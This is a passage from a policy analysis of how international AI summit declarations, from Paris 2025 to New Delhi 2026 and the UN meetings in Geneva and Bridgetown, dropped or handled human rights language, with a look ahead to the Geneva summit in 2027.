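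In February, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. On 29 April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the House of Lords which words the government wanted removed (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). Lord Vallance, the science minister, named none and offered to write to her with the details. When another peer raised the refusal to sign in July, the minister for gambling and heritage replied with a letter that repeated the two original reasons almost word for word and also identified no wording (Twycross, 2025).

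Tasioulas and colleagues say the UK refused to sign because it was aligning with Washington and preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. A Downing Street spokesman denied the first reason, saying "This isn't about the US," as quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

The rights wording is unlikely to have been Britain's real reason for not signing. Keir Starmer's government had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights five months before Paris, so it had little reason to object to a "global reflection" on the subject. The word "sustainable" was probably not the obstacle either, since Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit.

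The evidence is weaker for the United States. It had also signed the convention and the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but it did so under President Biden, and the Trump administration had taken office only three weeks before the Paris summit.

### A welcome shift or lip service

Tasioulas and two colleagues welcomed the text as a turn away from "the 'AI safety' rhetoric" about existential threats and towards concerns such as sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. This is a fair description of the subject matter, but it is less convincing about human rights, which the Bletchley signatories had mentioned just as often and had called critically important. The three also thought that the American and British refusals to sign were perhaps more significant than the text itself, and that the summit was a missed opportunity.

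ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation that had signed the 2023 open letter against the Bletchley agenda, was harsher. Its *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025) acknowledged the references to human rights and humanitarian law but called the language "weak and generic". It also objected that the summit had concentrated on private companies' AI and neglected its use by public bodies in welfare, migration and law enforcement, where some of the worst dangers lie. The Paris text indeed contains nothing on any of these three areas.

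ARTICLE 19 treated the Bletchley Declaration as the better model, although rights groups had complained in 2023 that governments were worrying about the wrong risks. It quoted the declaration's warnings about "significant risks" and the "urgency of addressing them", and found the tone in Paris "certainly different". Its complaint in 2025 was that governments hardly seemed to worry about risks at all.

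Safety advocates had reached a similar view for different reasons. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the leaked January draft "a wasted opportunity" and "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that it contained nothing "except for platitudes". The final text is so close to that draft that these criticisms also apply to it. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, urged countries not to sign.

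The two camps still disagree about which dangers come first, but they make nearly the same complaints about the Paris text. Both say that it names hardly any harms and makes nobody responsible for preventing them. Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, made both points in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, saying that the statement failed to build on earlier safety commitments and offered no way to hold technology companies accountable for harm.

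The host's priorities give the critics some support. When Emmanuel Macron described a European model for AI at the summit, he talked about intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. CSIS noted that he did not mention fundamental rights, long a pillar of EU policy on AI. Nothing in the Paris Statement prevented the EU from abandoning its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation in court. The EU had already done so by the time Tasioulas and colleagues published their commentary later that month.

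## New Delhi, February 2026: a declaration that does not mention human rights

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, which was the first held in the global South. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the governments' text, the New Delhi Declaration, with a list of those endorsing it. The body of the declaration, about 890 words long, does not refer to human rights as either a value or law, and it never uses the word "rights".

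The New Delhi declaration also omits privacy and accountability, as the Paris Statement did. It drops transparency, gender equality, consumer protection and information integrity, all of which the Paris Statement covered. It does not use "human-centric", an undemanding term that appears in the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. The adjective "human" occurs only in "human capital" and "human resource".

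### Access, growth and ten uses of "voluntary"

The declaration follows the summit's seven themes: AI resources, economic growth, trust, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. Under each theme the signatories describe what AI could do and then mention a new initiative. On AI resources, they recognise the importance of affordable access for all countries and "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. On growth, they take note of a Global AI Impact Commons, meant to help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere. On skills, they take note of a playbook for workforce development.

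The signatories "take note" six times. In UN General Assembly usage, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so it is weaker than even "welcome", the weak verb used at Bletchley. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories come closest to a promise in the last paragraph, where they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

The declaration mentions only national law. The charter is to promote access to AI "while respecting national laws", and the governments will work towards a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". Human rights law, by contrast, lets outsiders question how a government treats people on its own territory and can require that government to change its laws. A minister could cite the sovereignty wording to defend a surveillance system, and the declaration contains nothing that a critic could cite in response.

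The signatories also want countries to use AI "for the benefit of their citizens", but the UN covenant on civil and political rights protects everyone within a state's territory and jurisdiction, including migrants. The word "citizens" was probably loose drafting, but a reference to human rights would have corrected it.

Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, found that the declaration also omits the words "risk" and "safety". Both appeared often in the Bletchley declaration. The New Delhi signatories recognise the importance of security under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", then turn to industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The public interest could include human rights, but it is a poor substitute for them, because people often need a right when their government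 believes it conflicts with the public interest.

The removal of language that sounded like a warning cannot fully explain why the New Delhi declaration omits human rights. In Paris, governments dropped nearly all the language of risk but kept three mentions of human rights. Some clauses from Bletchley and Seoul also present rights as a benefit of AI rather than as a warning. These would have fitted into the New Delhi passage on social empowerment, where the signatories hope that AI will "uplift all sections of society" by giving people access to knowledge and services.

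### The draft of 10 February

The phrase "human rights" was already missing from the declaration before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a copy of the draft that officials in Brussels sent to EU delegations on 10 February. The draft has a blank for the number of countries, but otherwise the final text differs only in small corrections of grammar and spelling, such as "complementarity" for "complimentarily".

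The cover note calls this draft "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. If anyone removed a reference to human rights, they did so before 10 February. The draft does not show whether an earlier version contained such a reference or who, if anyone, objected to it.

China and India are less likely to have objected to human rights language than they may seem, since both had accepted the phrase "human rights based" in Paris. Every country that endorsed the New Delhi text also belongs to the UN General Assembly, which had adopted much stronger human rights wording on AI without a vote in March 2024. The US government had changed since then, and the Trump administration had never endorsed a rights clause at an AI summit. It may have objected, as may newcomers to the summits, such as Russia and Iran. Or perhaps nobody objected, and the drafters, working through seven themes about access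 and growth, never included human rights.

All twenty-seven EU members and the EU itself endorsed the declaration. Three months later, the EU ratified the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights. The European governments already accepted that human rights belong in AI policy, so their signatures in New Delhi are a bad guide to what they would accept elsewhere. The signatures do suggest that none of them thought the omission was reason enough to refuse to sign.

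### Ninety countries, and several other totals

The Indian ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. A La Télé headline gives 86 countries, the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales counts 89, and CEPA reports "some 91". CEPA counts the EU as a country, which would bring the ministry's 90 to 91. The lower figures may date from before the last governments joined, but the ministry does not give endorsement dates that would confirm this.

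The list includes China, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which both refused to sign in Paris. Russia and Ukraine are both on it, as are Iran and Israel, though each pair of governments agrees on very little. Of the twenty-eight countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

The best argument for the declaration is the breadth of its support. The United States signed at Seoul without China, and China signed in Paris without the United States, so New Delhi produced the first summit text since Bletchley that both endorsed. On this view, a vague text that keeps the two leading AI powers in the same process is worth more than a better one that either of them boycotts. If something goes wrong, the two countries may need to be in the habit of meeting, and governments can add firmer commitments later.

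Bologa agrees that the breadth was "by design" but is less impressed by the result. The commons, playbooks and guiding principles create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. According to CEPA's article, that is a low bar when companies and governments are deploying AI very fast.

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, including its clauses on human rights, and Russia and Iran, whatever their records, are already bound by both of the main UN human rights covenants. These facts count against the explanation that the New Delhi declaration omitted human rights to attract a broader group of signatories. That explanation is stronger if the United States had come to oppose such language since Bletchley. Its signature in New Delhi is consistent with that, but equally consistent with its having returned for other reasons, such as the absence from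 the text of "inclusive" and "sustainable", the two words it had reportedly objected to in Paris.

### Gains on sovereignty, silence on rights

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the declaration was widely welcomed for its attention to sovereignty, access to AI resources and locally relevant innovation. They also conclude that it falls short on human rights and sets up no way to track whether anyone keeps its voluntary commitments. Elonnai Hickok and Jason Pielemeier work on digital rights at the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights and press freedom groups, and Shashank Mohan and Jhalak Kakkar do so at the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi.

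Sovereignty here means a country's independence from foreign technology companies, not a government's shield against criticism. The four doubt that the summit delivered even that independence. American AI companies now use the language of sovereignty to market their own products, and poorer countries could end up "renting Big Tech's models".

Their complaint about tracking applies to human rights as well. Even if the governments had repeated the Paris clauses, no secretariat or review would have checked how they acted on them. Hickok and colleagues add that civil society groups had more opportunities to take part in this summit than in earlier ones, with sessions on the main programme and a side event for more than 400 people, but little influence on the outcome. The organisers kept them out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives.

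Derechos Digitales' *AI Impact Summit* (2026) argues in an angrier tone that neutral-sounding words such as "innovation", "trust" and "capacities" displace questions about transparency, due diligence and reparation for harm. It objects, for instance, that the praise for energy-efficient AI ignores the effects of data centres on the places where companies build them. The group also describes an exhibition hall where military and surveillance systems stood beside educational chatbots.

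In the same column, however, Derechos Digitales defends two parts of the declaration, partly because both China and the United States signed it. One is respect for national sovereignty, which leaves countries room to write rules suited to their own circumstances. That room helps people whose courts and legislators will use it to protect them, as Derechos Digitales acknowledges, but does little for anybody else. The other is the recognition of multilateral processes, which Derechos Digitales treats as support for UN work on limiting uses of AI that violate human rights. That reading is generous, because the signatories refer only to "existing international and other initiatives" and do not name the UN.

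The group also thought the declaration was much like its predecessors, an abstract statement issued alongside a market for investment deals. That is a fair judgement of its practical force, but New Delhi broke with the three earlier summits by omitting human rights. Each of them had produced at least one text with a rights clause.

### The UN meetings: Geneva and Bridgetown

If the summits no longer mention human rights, campaigners can look to the UN. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had committed to starting, first met in Geneva in July 2026. More than 170 countries took part. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports UN secretary-general António Guterres as saying that 111 of them had never joined an international discussion of AI before.

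According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, Guterres set out four priorities in New Delhi: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Human rights were not a separate priority, though red lines could protect them. Other speakers were more direct about human rights. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for the roughly forty governments of the Freedom Online Coalition, said that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats.

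Children received particular attention. 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* describes a joint statement asking for independent safety testing and oversight before AI systems reach children, and Guterres announced a child safety pledge with the same aim. Governments can link rights to safety more easily here than in most areas, because nearly every state has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the United States being the exception, and few politicians want to defend giving children untested products.

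By the autumn, the UN human rights office was using the language of frontier AI safety. In September, High Commissioner Volker Türk wrote to governments and frontier AI companies about "unprecedented risks" and a world "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). Amnesty had dismissed similar language as speculative in 2023.

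The Global Network Initiative and the Delhi centre organised an open letter of 2 October, which eighty organisations and individuals endorsed. According to APC's *MAP-AI Open Letter*, they hold that worries about advanced AI should reinforce attention to discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers, not displace it. They want governments to base their cooperation on international human rights law, but they do not want one comprehensive treaty or a single global regulator. States can also violate rights in the name of AI safety, and the letter's supporters ask governments to justify AI rules well and draw them narrowly.

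The UN and Barbados then held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. It was separate from the series that began at Bletchley, and the organisers had planned only pledges and calls to action, not a negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. The article does not cover how the Call treats human rights.

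Guterres also asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year. He listed its elements as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight, and support for countries that need it. He did not list human rights. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it was neither a treaty nor regulation.

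Such institutions could still protect rights in practice. A government that cannot test an imported system is unlikely to find out that the system treats some of its people worse than others. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned before the meeting that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. But whether anyone tests for discrimination depends on which tests the framework calls for. The Finnish government's account of Bridgetown offers little guidance on this, since Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* gives its main message as "human-centric" and well-governed AI.

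Meanwhile, smaller groups of governments were moving faster on frontier AI. According to Global Issues, 32 states and the European Commission backed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models. Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown meeting that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security.

### Plans for Geneva in June 2027

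Switzerland looked like a promising next host for anyone who wanted human rights language back in the declarations. When it first offered to hold a summit, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the government said the event would be a chance to highlight "international law and fundamental rights" in the development and use of AI.

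That aim is absent from the plan it approved fourteen months later. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The reference to safety has returned, but the announcement mentions neither human rights nor international law.

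The declaration may still differ from the press release. Rösti had argued for human rights at the UN only five weeks earlier, but he was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired in 2026. When he turned to the summit in the same speech, he talked about including developing countries and connecting rule-making with science and practical uses of AI. The Swiss may be leaving human rights to other forums, as the British did in 2023.

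The organisers of the October letter want the Geneva summit to raise money for AI governance grounded in human rights law and to hold governments and companies to their commitments. They have until 21 June 2027 to persuade the Swiss. The United Arab Emirates has said it will host the summit after Geneva.
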